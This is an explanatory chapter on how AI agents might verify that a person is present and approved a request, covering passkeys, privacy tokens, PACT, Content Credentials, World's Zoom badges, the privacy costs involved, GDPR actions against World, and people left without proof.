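Hardware can sign statements about what it recorded or how it was used, and an agent could ask for three kinds of evidence like this. A passkey signature records that a user touched or unlocked a device at a particular moment. A token shows that a request comes from a genuine device, or from someone who has stayed within a quota. Content Credentials record which camera or program made a file and how people edited it afterwards.

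Suppose Ana asks her bank's agent to transfer her savings to a builder and attaches a photograph of his invoice. All three kinds of evidence could be genuine even if a program wrote the request and chose the photograph.

### Passkeys and the meaning of a touch

A passkey is a private key that replaces the password for one website. It follows WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which calls the phone, laptop or security key that holds it an authenticator. When Ana sends her request, the check works like this:

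1. Ana, or a program on her laptop, writes the message $M$.
2. The bank's server sends a random challenge $n$.
3. The browser puts the challenge and the address of the website into a short record $D$.
4. The authenticator asks Ana to touch it, or to unlock it with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN. It then signs $\mathrm{Sign}_k(A, H(D))$, where $k$ is the passkey and $A$ is a record of its own.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key that Ana registered earlier, and passes the result to the agent.

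The authenticator's record $A$ contains a hash of the site's name and two flags. The "user present" flag means somebody touched the device, and the "user verified" flag means the device also checked a fingerprint, face or PIN. Because the signature covers the site's address, a look-alike website cannot collect a signature that the real bank would accept.

But the signature does not cover $M$. A program could have written the message in step 1, and Ana might have touched her phone because she thought she was logging in. The bank can make the signature depend on the message by calculating the challenge as $n = H(r, M)$, with a new random number $r$ each time. If the message were changed later, the signature would no longer match it. This still doesn't show that Ana read the message, because the prompt on her phone normally names the website and not the request. Another W3C standard, Secure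 Payment Confirmation, has the browser display the payee and the amount and include them in what the authenticator signs. If the browser works as specified, that is good evidence that she approved the payment, but a program could still have written the request.

The flags are also only as trustworthy as the device that sets them. A password manager can hold passkeys in software, and the bank has to trust the software's report that a person touched the device. Authenticators can prove their make and model at registration with an attestation from the manufacturer. Manufacturers share each attestation key among at least 100,000 devices to stop websites from using it to track people. However, the passkeys that most people use, which Apple or Google copies between their devices, generally come without an attestation. A simple security key also cannot identify who is touching it, and a phone may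 accept a PIN that the whole family knows.

### Tokens for genuine devices

Privacy Pass is a protocol that lets people show they have already passed a check without revealing who they are. Mozilla (2026) traces it to 2018, when it was meant to spare users of the Tor anonymity network from repeated CAPTCHAs. A user solves one CAPTCHA and receives several tokens, which work like the blind-signed numbers described earlier. Each token lets the user skip one later challenge.

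Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, replace the CAPTCHA with a check of the device. Apple verifies that the phone or computer is genuine, an issuer signs a limited batch of one-time tokens, and the device presents one when a website requests it. *Private Access Tokens*, a draft by Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues (2021), gives the aim as letting a service limit access "without tracking client identity" and contains no promise to detect humans.

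If Ana's phone sends such a token with her request, the bank learns that the request involved a genuine Apple device that has not used up its allowance. The token is still valid if a program on the phone wrote and sent the message. An attacker who wants a hundred allowances needs a hundred phones, which makes mass fraud more expensive but hardly matters to someone who wants to rob one customer.

Attestation could also cover the visitor's software. Google proposed something close to this in Web Environment Integrity, which would have told websites which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using, but abandoned it in 2023. Mozilla argues that if sites had admitted only approved browsers, building a new one would have become virtually impossible. It also objects to Apple's tokens because they tie access to expensive hardware from a few manufacturers. Describing the visitor's software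 more exactly seems to make attestation better at excluding automation, but it also gives more power to whoever approves the software. Even an approved browser could display words that Ana had copied from a chatbot.

### PACT

Mozilla, Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others began outlining an alternative, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), at a W3C workshop in May 2026. Because bots do most of their damage by acting on a scale that no person could, a site using PACT may only need to limit how much each visitor can do. The site could tie that limit to any resource that an attacker cannot cheaply acquire in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number.

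*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), the July 2026 draft specification, describes the browser protocol whose nullifiers came up in an earlier section. A site that already knows Ana, such as a newspaper she subscribes to, acts as an "anchor" and gives her browser a few endorsements. When she visits the bank's site, her browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential from the bank's "moderator", which may be the bank itself. The credential contains a hidden balance. On each visit, the browser proves that the balance passes the bank's test, and the moderator can raise or lower the balance without seeing it. *ACT* (2026) specifies one building block, which resembles a prepaid card that gives anonymous change.

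The moderator learns that one of its trusted anchors endorsed Ana, but not which one. Mozilla points out that because the moderator cannot tell strong anchors from weak ones, in practice it has to limit every newcomer to the access it would allow for the weakest anchor. An anchor may endorse people for solving a CAPTCHA, so a new PACT credential is poor evidence that a human is involved.

Schlesinger and colleagues give a simple formula for the damage that a malicious user can do. If the user has $E$ endorsements and can make $X$ requests with each resulting credential before the moderator revokes it, the total is

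$X \times E$.

Five endorsements at 200 requests each total 1,000 requests. Anyone who steals an anchor's signing key can make as many endorsements as they like, which removes the limit.

PACT's designers do not present it as a proof of humanity. Cloudflare announced it as a way for "humans and bots" to show that their traffic is not malicious. Schlesinger, summarising the workshop for a W3C mailing list, wrote that the group counted browser AI agents among the software it should serve. According to Schlesinger and colleagues, an agent can present its user's credential, and the site cannot tell from the credential which of them is acting. The user's balance falls if the agent misbehaves.

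An honest AI company could instead run its own anchor, and sites could keep its agents' credentials separate from people's. But that would only label agents whose operators want them labelled. Maleki and colleagues set the condition for World ID that nobody can resell or share a credential, and the same condition applies to these quotas.

So a PACT credential could help the bank stop one caller from flooding its agent with requests, but the agent could learn almost nothing from it about whether to move Ana's savings.

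### Content Credentials

The third kind of evidence describes a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the standard behind Content Credentials. When a camera that supports it takes a picture $F$, it writes a list of statements $a_1, \dots, a_j$, such as the camera's model and the time. In outline, it then signs

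$\mathrm{Sign}_k(H(F), H(a_1), \dots, H(a_j))$.

Changing a pixel or a statement in the signed record invalidates the signature. If someone crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one. An image generator can also sign a record stating that AI made the picture.

The signing key normally belongs to the camera or the software company, so the signature identifies a tool rather than a person. Suppose Ana's phone photographs the builder's invoice and signs the picture. The agent can check that this phone took the picture and that nobody has altered it since. But if the "invoice" was a computer-generated image on a screen, the signature would still be valid. The signature also doesn't show who sent the picture, because it travels with the file. Any person or program that receives a copy can attach it to a new message,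 and the signature will still verify. A photographer can add a signed statement of identity, but it identifies only the photographer, who may not be the sender.

If Ana's passkey signed a challenge calculated from both the message and the photograph, the agent would have evidence from the passkey, not the camera, that the passkey's holder approved sending them together.

Cameras can also sign false records. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its Content Credentials service and revoked all the certificates it had issued, after a photographer showed that its Z6III camera could sign a picture it had not taken. The cryptography worked, but the camera's rules for deciding what to sign were faulty. Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their certificates too. An agent that had not checked for the revocation would have kept accepting the false pictures.

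More often, the record never reaches the agent, because many platforms discard metadata, usually including Content Credentials, when they compress an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was not real. The C2PA standard allows an invisible watermark that helps software find the lost record, but this works only if the watermark survives and the receiving software looks for it. An agent therefore cannot assume that a picture without a record is fake, just as it cannot assume that a customer without a credential is a machine.

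### World's badges on Zoom

World's badges for Zoom meetings test whether this sort of evidence can keep up with live video. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that the badges became generally available to Zoom's enterprise customers on 18 October 2026. If the Orb image, the new selfie and the meeting's video all match, a badge appears on the participant's video tile, visible to everyone in the meeting.

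Comparing the face in the video with the one the Orb recorded improves on a passkey. It should stop a fraudster who authenticates on his own phone while sending the meeting a generated picture of the finance chief, because the two faces would not match. It is harder to catch a person who sends an animated copy of their own face and lets a program do the talking. The video would show the right face, and in its announcement Zoom (2026) does not explain how the check would distinguish a good copy from the person.

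A badge can also remain on an account after the verified person has stopped using it. According to Torpey, a single face check keeps the badge on that Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. Zoom offers a waiting room that requires a check before entry, and lets organisers request another during the call. Somebody about to approve a payment should have a new check done during the call, since an old badge is weak evidence of who is there now.

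The check analyses video but not audio, according to SecurityBrief US, so a badge does not show that the voice is genuine. Nor does it establish the person's name. An enrolled stranger who joined under the finance chief's name could get a badge for his own face. A colleague would notice that it was the wrong man, but an agent would need a trusted picture of the finance chief for comparison.

There is little public evidence of how accurate the check is. SecurityBrief US reports World's description, "a high level of assurance", and Zoom's announcement gives no error rate. Two rates would matter here: how often an impostor passes, and how often an honest participant fails. If the check wrongly rejected one honest person in 100, then a meeting of ten would have a chance of

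$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$

of including at least one real person without a badge. The list of early customers is not much help. Pantera Capital, one of the first partners, led a purchase of 52.5 million dollars' worth of World's cryptocurrency in July, so its use of the product isn't independent evidence that it works.

### Liveness checks against deepfakes

Any selfie check depends on a liveness check, which tests whether the face belongs to a living person who is present at that moment. Published tests by outsiders have had discouraging results, though they are getting old. In *Seeing is Living?* (2022), Li and colleagues tested commercial liveness services with deepfakes and found that most had no defence designed to detect them. The services that did have one could still miss crude deepfakes while catching better ones.

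Software that looks for signs of manipulation in a video has had similar trouble outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) collected deepfakes that people had circulated in 2024. Open-source detectors scored about half as high on its videos as on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as trained human analysts. Neither study covers World's check or the video and audio deepfake detection that Zoom introduced in October 2026 (Sugue, 2026, *Zoom unveils AI governance tools for businesses users*). Both the fakes and the defences have also changed since the studies.

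Device attestation can help against injection attacks, which bypass the camera. The usual certification tests cover masks, photographs and screens, but not these attacks. If a phone can prove that its software is unmodified and that the picture came straight from its own sensor, bypassing the camera becomes much harder. The liveness software still has to determine whether the sensor captured a real person.

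### Combining the evidence

To check whether a person is present, an agent needs evidence that is new, physical and tied to one holder. It should send a fresh challenge and require an attested authenticator to verify the user before answering. The personhood credential should answer the same challenge from the same device. For an important request, the agent can add a live face check tied to the credential, as BioBind does. If the agent accepts these proofs separately, each may come from a different person.

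| What the agent checks | Is a person present now? | Did that person write the message? |
|---|---|---|
| A device token or PACT credential | Unknown | Unknown |
| Content Credentials on an attached photograph | Unknown | Unknown |
| A passkey signature on a new challenge | Probably, if the authenticator is honest | Unknown |
| An attested passkey and a personhood credential on one device | Very likely, when the device was unlocked | Unknown |
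| The same, with the message in the challenge and on a screen that other software cannot alter | Very likely, when the device was unlocked | Unknown, but someone at the device very likely approved it |
| The same, with a live face check tied to the credential | Very likely the enrolled person, if the liveness check works | Unknown, but the enrolled person very likely approved it |

Each of these checks covers only the moment it is made, so the agent has to ask for a new one just before any step that depends on Ana being present.

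No combination of these tools shows that Ana wrote the message. Even a tamper-proof keyboard that signed every keystroke would show only that somebody typed the words, which a chatbot could have suggested. A bank seldom needs to know who wrote a message. A client who signs a letter drafted by a secretary is still bound by it, and the bank can likewise act on a transfer that Ana has read and approved. A dating site does care who wrote the messages, but a signature from her phone can't establish that.

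## What does the proof cost in privacy?

Every check that makes an agent more certain about the person it is dealing with also gives somebody information about that person. The issuer learns something when Ana enrols, as does the company that runs the agent each time she uses her credential. They may learn more by comparing records. A thief or a government could obtain any of this information years later.

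Ana's bank already knows her name, so a different agent better illustrates the loss of privacy. Suppose a newspaper has an agent that takes tips from the public and asks for a personhood credential so that nobody can flood it with machine-written tips. Ana wants to report that her employer falsifies safety records, but she doesn't want anyone to find out that the tip came from her.

### What a zero-knowledge proof hides, and from whom

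The proof gives Ana no privacy from the issuer at enrolment, because the issuer has to examine her before she has anything to prove. A passport office checks her name, and World photographs her eyes at a known time and place. The data protection authority in Bavaria, where World has its European headquarters, found that World's servers received each newcomer's iris code together with a public key, and that the key then went onto a public blockchain (BayLDA, 2025). If World recorded each pair, it would know which key belonged to which eyes. It still could not tell from a later proof where the owner was using the credential, because the proof hides the key.

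When Ana contacts the newspaper, the proof hides her name and her place on the issuer's list. The newspaper still gets her nullifier, a pseudonym that stays the same whenever she returns. It also sees the time and her network address, which often identifies a household or an office.

The newspaper also learns whatever else it asks her to prove. If she proves that she is a licensed structural engineer in a town that has two of them, the newspaper can narrow her identity to two people, however good the cryptography is. Even knowing who issued her credential can help identify her, since few people hold one from a small country's passport office.

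### Comparing records

The newspaper and the bank cannot match Ana's nullifiers, even if they pool their records. But the proof does not hide her home network address, which may appear in both logs a few minutes apart.

Timing can also lead back to the issuer's records. Suppose the issuer has enrolled $G$ people, and a fraction $q$ of their phones contact it in any given minute, for example to fetch an updated list. If the newspaper tells the issuer when Ana visited, the number of other people whose phones were in contact at all $v$ of those times is about

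$G \times q^v$.

With 16,777,216 people enrolled and one phone in 1,000 active each minute, about 16,777 others fit after one visit and 17 after two. After three, the expected number is 0.02, so Ana is probably the only person left. Her nullifier makes the comparison possible, because it shows the newspaper that the three visits came from one person. (People keep regular hours, so in practice it might take a few more visits.)

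A phone can avoid this by fetching updates on a fixed schedule, or through a relay that hides its address. World ID had this kind of exposure in the period that BayLDA first examined, from July 2023 to March 2024, because World received the user's network address whenever they used it.

### When someone gets hold of the secret

Ana's phone calculates each nullifier from her secret $s$ and the service's public name. Anyone who extracts $s$ from her phone, or from a back-up copy, can therefore calculate her nullifier for every service and look for it in old logs. Police who seized the phone could find out whether she had used the tip line last year. They would not need to break the zero-knowledge proof, which protects her only while no one else knows $s$.

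Adding the month to the context would not help much, because the police could try every month. Secure hardware can stop them from copying $s$, but someone who forces Ana to unlock the phone may be able to make it calculate the nullifiers. The one-time tokens that issuers sign blindly are safer in this respect. If the phone deletes each token after use, nothing left on it connects Ana to her earlier visits.

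### The conversation next to the proof

A website that checks a credential before letting someone vote may keep only the pseudonym and the vote. An agent usually also keeps the conversation in its logs, and sometimes in its memory. Ana might mention the site where she works and a meeting that three people attended. Her employer could then identify her from the text alone, even though the credential did not reveal who she was.

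This has happened with much less revealing text. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters from the New York Times soon identified one user as a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Her searches mentioned her town and people with her surname, and the number showed that they all came from the same user.

A nullifier links a person's conversations the way AOL's number linked a person's searches. If Ana reveals who she is in one of six conversations, the newspaper can attach all six to her. Without the credential, it would have to guess that they came from the same person.

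The proof may also make the log more useful as evidence. Anyone can fake a record of Schnorr's back-and-forth proof, so such a record convinces nobody else. But anyone who obtains the log can later check a proof that a phone sent in a single message. If the challenge covered Ana's message, the log contains evidence that someone with her secret approved those exact words. A bank wants that evidence in case of a dispute over a transfer, but a source who fears retaliation would be better off without it.

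The newspaper can reduce these risks. Separate software could check the proof and pass only the result to the agent, so that the nullifier never enters the agent's memory. If the newspaper doesn't need to recognise returning sources, it could use a new context for each conversation. It could also delete the logs quickly. But if its agent runs on another company's model, that company may keep its own copy of the conversation. The mathematics protects Ana's name even if the newspaper is dishonest, but she has to trust the companies to keep their promises about the conversation.

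### Regulators and World

The European disputes over World are largely about whether an iris code with no name attached is personal data. If it is, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, and people generally have a right to have it deleted.

World argued that its iris codes were not personal data because it did not link them to names. BayLDA rejected this argument in December 2024, since an iris code distinguishes one person from everyone else and World used it to decide whether that person could register and receive cryptocurrency. The authority also reprimanded World under Article 32 of the GDPR, which covers security, for storing the codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024.

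World had by then changed its system. In May 2024 it began splitting each iris code between separate parties. A simple version works as follows. For each bit $c_i$ of Ana's code, one party stores a random number $a_i$ and another stores $b_i = c_i - a_i$, in an arithmetic that wraps round at some large number, as hours do on a clock. Neither number reveals the bit. When a newcomer arrives with the code $x$, the number of bits that differ between the two codes is

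$\sum_i x_i + \sum_i (1 - 2x_i)\,c_i$.

Because $c_i = a_i + b_i$, the second sum splits into a part that the first party can calculate and a part that the second party can. They add their results and learn how far apart the codes are, without reassembling Ana's code.

World's first version also combined partial results from two parties, although both saw the newcomer's full code. The authority decided that the pieces were still personal data. The two parties, Tools for Humanity's German company and a subsidiary of the Worldcoin Foundation, both had to follow the instructions of the Foundation, which ran the system. Both used Amazon's cloud, so a skilled thief might get both sets of pieces from one place, and a government could demand them. The authority accepted that the position might be different if an independent organisation controlled some of the pieces. But it argued that World used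 the pieces to recognise people every day, so calling them anonymous was contradictory.

Splitting makes theft harder, since a thief needs more than one database. It offers less protection against someone who has the cooperation of the parties holding the databases. A government that had scanned Ana's eyes at a border could ask those parties to check the scan against their data and find out whether she had enrolled, though not what she had done with her credential.

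The Bavarian orders rest mainly on Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR, which require a legal basis for using personal data and set stricter conditions for biometrics, and on Article 17, the right to erasure. World had asked newcomers for consent to the first comparison. It relied on its own "legitimate interest" to keep their codes and compare them with those of everyone who came later. The authority told World to obtain explicit consent for this as well, to let people erase their data, and to delete what it had collected up to 13 December 2024. World had objected that deletion would defeat the purpose of the system.

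According to BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024), these orders apply across Europe, but their deadlines begin only when the decision becomes final, and World told the authority it would appeal. Damien Kieran, the privacy chief of Tools for Humanity, told Euronews (2024) that World no longer stored codes in the way the decision criticised. By then World was splitting the codes into three pieces, as Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator* reports. Without a clear definition of anonymisation, Kieran said, "we lose perhaps our most powerful tool" for protecting privacy.

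Spain acted earlier, in March 2024, when its data protection agency, the AEPD, used the urgent powers in Article 66(1) to stop World from collecting data there. According to the law firm Letslaw, the agency's reasons included poor information for users, the collection of data from minors and the lack of any way to withdraw consent. Spain's National Court upheld the suspension, and in June 2024 the company made a binding commitment to suspend its activity.

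In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the agency it planned to return and open a new location in Barcelona. It said it now anonymised data once the data left the Orb, and that users kept their own biometric data on their phones. The agency responded on 13 February with a warning under Article 58(2)(a), which covers plans that may break the law. AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) questions whether users really control data that they can reach only through the company's app. It also finds that the company's risk assessments had not settled whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, a question that includes considering a method without biometrics.

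The agency added that well-designed local authentication can be less intrusive than identification. By that reasoning, comparing Ana's face with a record on her own phone would be easier to justify than comparing her eyes with millions of others. The warning is neither a fine nor a finding that World broke the law, as PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026) points out. On 16 February the agency announced that the relaunch was on hold, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

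Elsewhere the main objection was to paying people for scans. heise online's *World* reports that Brazil's regulator banned World from paying for iris scans because payment influences people's free will. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court gave World seven days to delete the biometric data it had collected there. The court found that World had breached the country's Data Protection Act by failing to carry out a proper impact assessment and by undermining consent with cryptocurrency payments. In Spain, World planned to offer benefits such as digital subscriptions instead of cryptocurrency, but these are still an inducement.

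### Would routine proof end anonymous speech?

Even with stricter rules for iris scans, people might have to show a credential before they could speak at all. Ana can post on many forums today without proving anything. If most people had credentials, a forum would lose few members by demanding one, and an issuer could then stop Ana from posting there by refusing or revoking hers. She probably cannot check the cryptography herself, so fear of her government might keep her silent even if the proof would have fully hidden her identity. Once every phone can handle a request for proof of humanity, services could also easily start asking for age, nationality or a name.

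Identifiers tend to spread this way. The United States introduced Social Security numbers in 1936 to track workers' earnings. Banks, universities and landlords used them to identify people, even though the government printed "not for identification" on the cards for decades.

Adler and colleagues value anonymity too, noting that it lets people under oppressive regimes speak without fear of retribution. But they argue that anonymity may not survive without action. If AI-run accounts overwhelm online services, institutions may turn to systems that link a person's legal identity to a complete record of what they do online. They point to a 2024 proposal by Chinese authorities for a national system linking online activity to legal identities.

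From 2007, South Korea required its larger websites to verify commenters' identities. Hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one internet company in 2011, and the Constitutional Court struck the rule down a year later. The case supports Adler and colleagues on both points, since a democracy did resort to full identity checks and large stores of personal details did attract thieves.

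Their reply works well where a credential replaces an identity check. A service that would have demanded a scan of Ana's passport learns far less from a zero-knowledge proof, and Adler and colleagues want policymakers to determine where people may use one instead of identification. The reply is weak when a service would otherwise have asked for nothing, as the newspaper might have, because the credential then only adds to what Ana reveals. The technology cannot stop services from demanding a credential in such cases, so laws or public pressure would have to.

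### What potential users said

Whether people would trust such a credential is a separate question from whether they should. Ide and Sharma (2025), in a paper also called *Personhood Credentials*, interviewed 23 people in October 2024. Ten lived in the United States, twelve in the EU or Britain and one in New Zealand. The researchers recruited them through social media and crowdsourcing sites and paid each $30 for a 90-minute interview. Participants watched a video explaining the credentials, discussed six hypothetical uses, such as opening a bank account or using a chatbot, and sketched their own designs. They also completed a short survey.

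Governments were the most popular issuers in all six scenarios, followed by non-profit organisations. Some participants accepted private companies for social media and chatbots. One participant did not want a government credential for social media because it would add "another layer of surveillance". Another worried that a small group of issuers would hold everyone's information and could abuse that power. A woman who had heard of World ID preferred to stay with email because she at least knew what an email provider kept. Others saw advantages. One was a gamer who was tired of playing against bots, and another was a woman who suspected that bots were taking places in the paid surveys she relied on for income.

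The sample was too small to show how common any of these views are. Participants were also unusually well educated, with 65% holding a graduate degree, and 65% had a background in technology. They were mostly judging a video and a set of scenarios, not a credential they had used.

Even so, several of their suggestions would have undone the privacy they wanted. To prevent misuse, some proposed restricting credentials by location or holding video calls in which applicants would film the whole room. One suggested that companies keep synchronised copies of everyone's information, so that each could notice if another misused it. Every company would then have the combined record that separate pseudonyms are meant to prevent.

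## Who would be left without a proof, and how should an agent treat them?

Many people will have no credential to show an agent because they cannot get one, have lost theirs, or, like several people Ide and Sharma interviewed, do not trust the issuer. What an agent should infer from a missing proof depends on how many people could have shown one.

### Documents, phones and distance

About 800 million people, or one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. In the 2021 edition of its *ID4D Global Dataset*, the World Bank found that more than half of those without one were children whose births had not been registered. In low- and middle-income countries, 95% of adults now have an ID, according to Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*.

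But a paper or plastic card is of little use to someone messaging an agent. According to the latest World Bank figure, 2.8 billion people have no access to a digital ID (Liang, 2026, *2.8B still excluded from digital ID as new gender gaps emerge*). Even in countries that offer one, only 32% of adults have access to it and 23% use it. Ownership ranges from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Türkiye.

The World Bank also asked adults without ID in low-income countries why they had none. They most often mentioned the required documents (46%), the distance to a registration point (44%) and the cost (40%). At least 90 countries require everyone who registers to show a birth certificate, which is hard on people whose births were not recorded. Stateless people may not be eligible for ID. *Asia-Pacific digital identity rollout reveals widening regional divide* (Liang, 2026) reports concern that digital systems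 could deepen their exclusion.

A credential stored on a phone also excludes people without a suitable phone. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, reported in September 2026 that 3.4 billion people do not use mobile internet, although more than 90% of them live within range of a signal. At the end of 2025, a basic internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Prices have risen since then because AI data centres are competing for the same memory chips. About 210 million fewer women than men in these countries own a smartphone, according to AAP's *810 million women still not using mobile internet*.

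These groups overlap, so their figures cannot be added together. Many people in them are offline and will never message a bank's agent. The agent is more likely to meet people with limited internet access, such as the roughly 710 million who got online through shared phones in 2024. Someone who borrows her brother's phone may have to keep her secret key on a device he controls, or use his credential.

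World ID does not require documents, but people must travel to an Orb to enrol. According to EconoTimes, those who have not made the trip can use a quick phone check called Proof of Presence or prove details from a government credential. Neither method shows that a person has enrolled only once.

### Bodies that scanners cannot read

Some people try to enrol and fail. Manual work wears down fingerprints, and ageing skin makes them harder to read. In 2009 doctors in Singapore described a cancer patient whom American immigration officers had held for four hours because a chemotherapy drug had removed his fingerprints. Iris scanners have trouble with some eye diseases and cannot enrol a person who has no irises. Someone who is blind or paralysed may be unable to pass a liveness check that asks people to follow a dot or turn their heads.

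Skill with digital services matters as well as anatomy. Women's World Banking's *How policymakers can close the digital ID gender gap* argues that inexperience makes biometric capture and authentication harder, especially for women, rural people and the elderly.

Issuers rarely publish failure rates by age, disability or occupation, so it is hard to say how many people each problem affects. In 2018 the head of India's identity authority told the Supreme Court that, overall, Aadhaar authentication for government services succeeded 88% of the time. The 12% of attempts that failed would include some caused by network faults and some by people who succeeded on a later try, as well as those caused by worn fingerprints.

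Children are a special case because their bodies change. Aadhaar takes no fingerprints or iris scans from children under five, and World enrols only adults. An agent that required an Orb credential would therefore reject every child who contacted it, including one asking for help.

### Fingerprints at the ration shop

The best evidence of the harm such failures cause comes from India's largest welfare programme, which supplies subsidised food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied reforms in the state of Jharkhand that required people to match a fingerprint to their Aadhaar record before collecting their rations. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

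The reforms had two stages, and only the first was a randomised experiment, in which some areas introduced the fingerprint check before others. The check alone did not reduce the theft of food, and people who had not already registered an Aadhaar number with the programme received about 10% less. Theft fell only later, when the state began using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send them, and honest beneficiaries lost out at that stage too.

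In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues object that public summaries of the study gave the impression of experimental evidence that the check had reduced theft. In the randomised stage, the check harmed honest people without a matching reduction in theft. The reduction came from a further change in how the state used the data. An agent that demands proof can likewise shut people out without stopping the fraud, if the thieves are shopkeepers with valid credentials of their own.

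### People who refuse, and people who lose their proof

A person may be able to enrol but have good reasons not to, like the source in the previous section who feared that her employer would identify her. Refusing becomes harder when the Orb is in the employer's office. Even if the company never made the scan compulsory, someone who declined would be the only person in a Zoom meeting without a badge.

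Other people had a proof and lost it. The World Bank found that 63 countries issue the first ID free of charge, but it knew of only 15 that replace one free in all circumstances. People also move, change citizenship or flee. Adler and colleagues argue that personhood credentials must survive such changes, and that even the fear of losing access can be a burden. A scanner can also wrongly flag an honest newcomer as a duplicate, which leaves them in much the same position as someone who has lost a phone.

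### How much does a missing proof reveal?

Let $h$ be the share of an agent's counterparts who are human, and $a$ the share of those humans who show a valid proof when asked. Assume for now that machines never have one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a counterpart without a proof is human is

$h(1 - a) / (h(1 - a) + (1 - h))$.

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 counterparts are human, and that 20% of the humans show a proof. The other 720 humans and all 100 machines show none, so the probability that a counterpart without a proof is human is 720/820, or 88%. The agent would have estimated 90% before asking, so a missing proof is almost no evidence that the counterpart is a machine.

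| Humans who show a proof | Humans without one | Machines without one | Chance that an unproven counterpart is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 20% | 720 | 100 | 88% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 80% | 180 | 100 | 64% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

Wider adoption leaves fewer people without a proof but makes their position worse. At 95% adoption, only 45 people lack one, and the agent would be justified in thinking that each of them is probably a machine. They look more suspicious only because other people enrolled.

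Adler and colleagues cite an economic theory, known as the unravelling result, that suggests how voluntary proof could reach that point. When people can verify something good about themselves, those who do so make the rest look worse. Some of the rest then verify too, which makes the remainder look worse still, until anyone who offers no proof is assumed to lack the good quality. Adler and colleagues apply the theory to AI agents that do not show whether a trustworthy person is behind them, but it works the same way for people who do not prove they are human. The full result assumes that everyone who has the good quality can easily prove it. A stateless refugee is human but cannot easily prove it, so an agent may wrongly treat her lack of proof as evidence that she is not.

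The figures also depend on who is likely to be calling. Suppose everyone with a digital ID used it as their proof, and machines made up the same share of callers in Bolivia and Türkiye. A caller without proof would then be human 90% of the time in Bolivia and 63% of the time in Türkiye. A designer who applied a worldwide average would make the agent too suspicious of Bolivians without proof.

Adjusting for what counterparts say about themselves is riskier. Suppose that 100 of the 900 humans are over 80, and that 60 of those have no proof. If the 100 machines claimed to be over 80 as often as people do, about 11 of them would, and an unproven counterpart who made that claim would be human 84% of the time. But an impostor that knew the agent made allowances for old people would say it was old. If all 100 machines did, the figure would drop to 60 in 160, or 37.5%.

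The assumption that machines never have a proof is too optimistic, since people sell and rent theirs. If half of the machines had a rented proof, then at 95% adoption an unproven counterpart would be human 47% of the time instead of 31%, and the fifty machines with rented proofs would pass the check. The trade in proofs is therefore a reason to treat people without one less harshly.

### Three default policies

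The harshest policy is to treat every unproven counterpart as a machine. At 20% adoption, this turns away 720 people to stop 100 machines. At 95%, it turns away 45 people. A business might accept that, but a disproportionate number of them will be old, poor, disabled or undocumented, and they may have nowhere else to go. The policy also rewards anyone who can block a victim's proof from reaching the agent.

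An agent could instead treat everyone as human unless something shows otherwise, such as an admission of being an AI. This turns no honest person away, but it also lets in all 100 machines. That hardly matters for a question about opening hours. In an online poll or a giveaway, it harms the honest participants whose votes count for less or who miss out on free samples.

The third policy asks for proof only before particular actions. Adler and colleagues favour something like it, arguing that credentials are less likely to exclude people if they unlock extra parts of a service and the basic service doesn't require them. People without a proof still lose those extra parts, and the policy fails them badly if the protected action is the one they most need, as with the food rations in Jharkhand. Machines can still do damage through the unprotected actions, for instance by flooding an agent with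 questions. A company may also keep protecting more actions, because each addition is convenient for the company and excludes few people.

Which actions belong on the list depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that the counterpart is human, $C_h$ the harm of treating a human as a machine, and $C_m$ the harm of treating a machine as a human. The agent does less expected harm by treating the counterpart as human whenever

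$p \times C_h > (1 - p) \times C_m$.

At 95% adoption, $p$ is 31%, so the agent should give the benefit of the doubt if wronging a person is more than about 2.2 times as bad as being fooled by a machine. At 99% adoption, the ratio needed is about 11. Ignoring a real plea for an ambulance is bad enough to exceed both thresholds, so the agent should respond to one in either case. In a close ballot, though, counting a machine's vote could well be worse than asking a real voter to use another route.

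The third policy is best for most agents, as long as "treating someone as human" does not mean giving them whatever they ask for. An agent can keep a customer's data private and take her distress seriously without letting her move money, even if she hasn't proved she is human. Ana could still make her transfer without a personhood credential, because the transfer depends on her identity and authority.

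### Letting more people in

Accepting several issuers is the most obvious remedy. Ide and Sharma recommend giving people a choice of how to verify themselves, and a person with worn fingerprints might have a passport. If one issuer reaches 80% of people and a second reaches half of the rest, coverage rises to 90%, but anyone who qualifies with both can appear as two people, as Porcelli's formula implies. The agent could reserve the second issuer for those who cannot use the first, but then somebody has to check that they have no credential from the first. The two issuers would have to compare records, perhaps in split form as World does with its iris codes. This works only if both hold the same kind of record, which a passport office and a network of friends do not.

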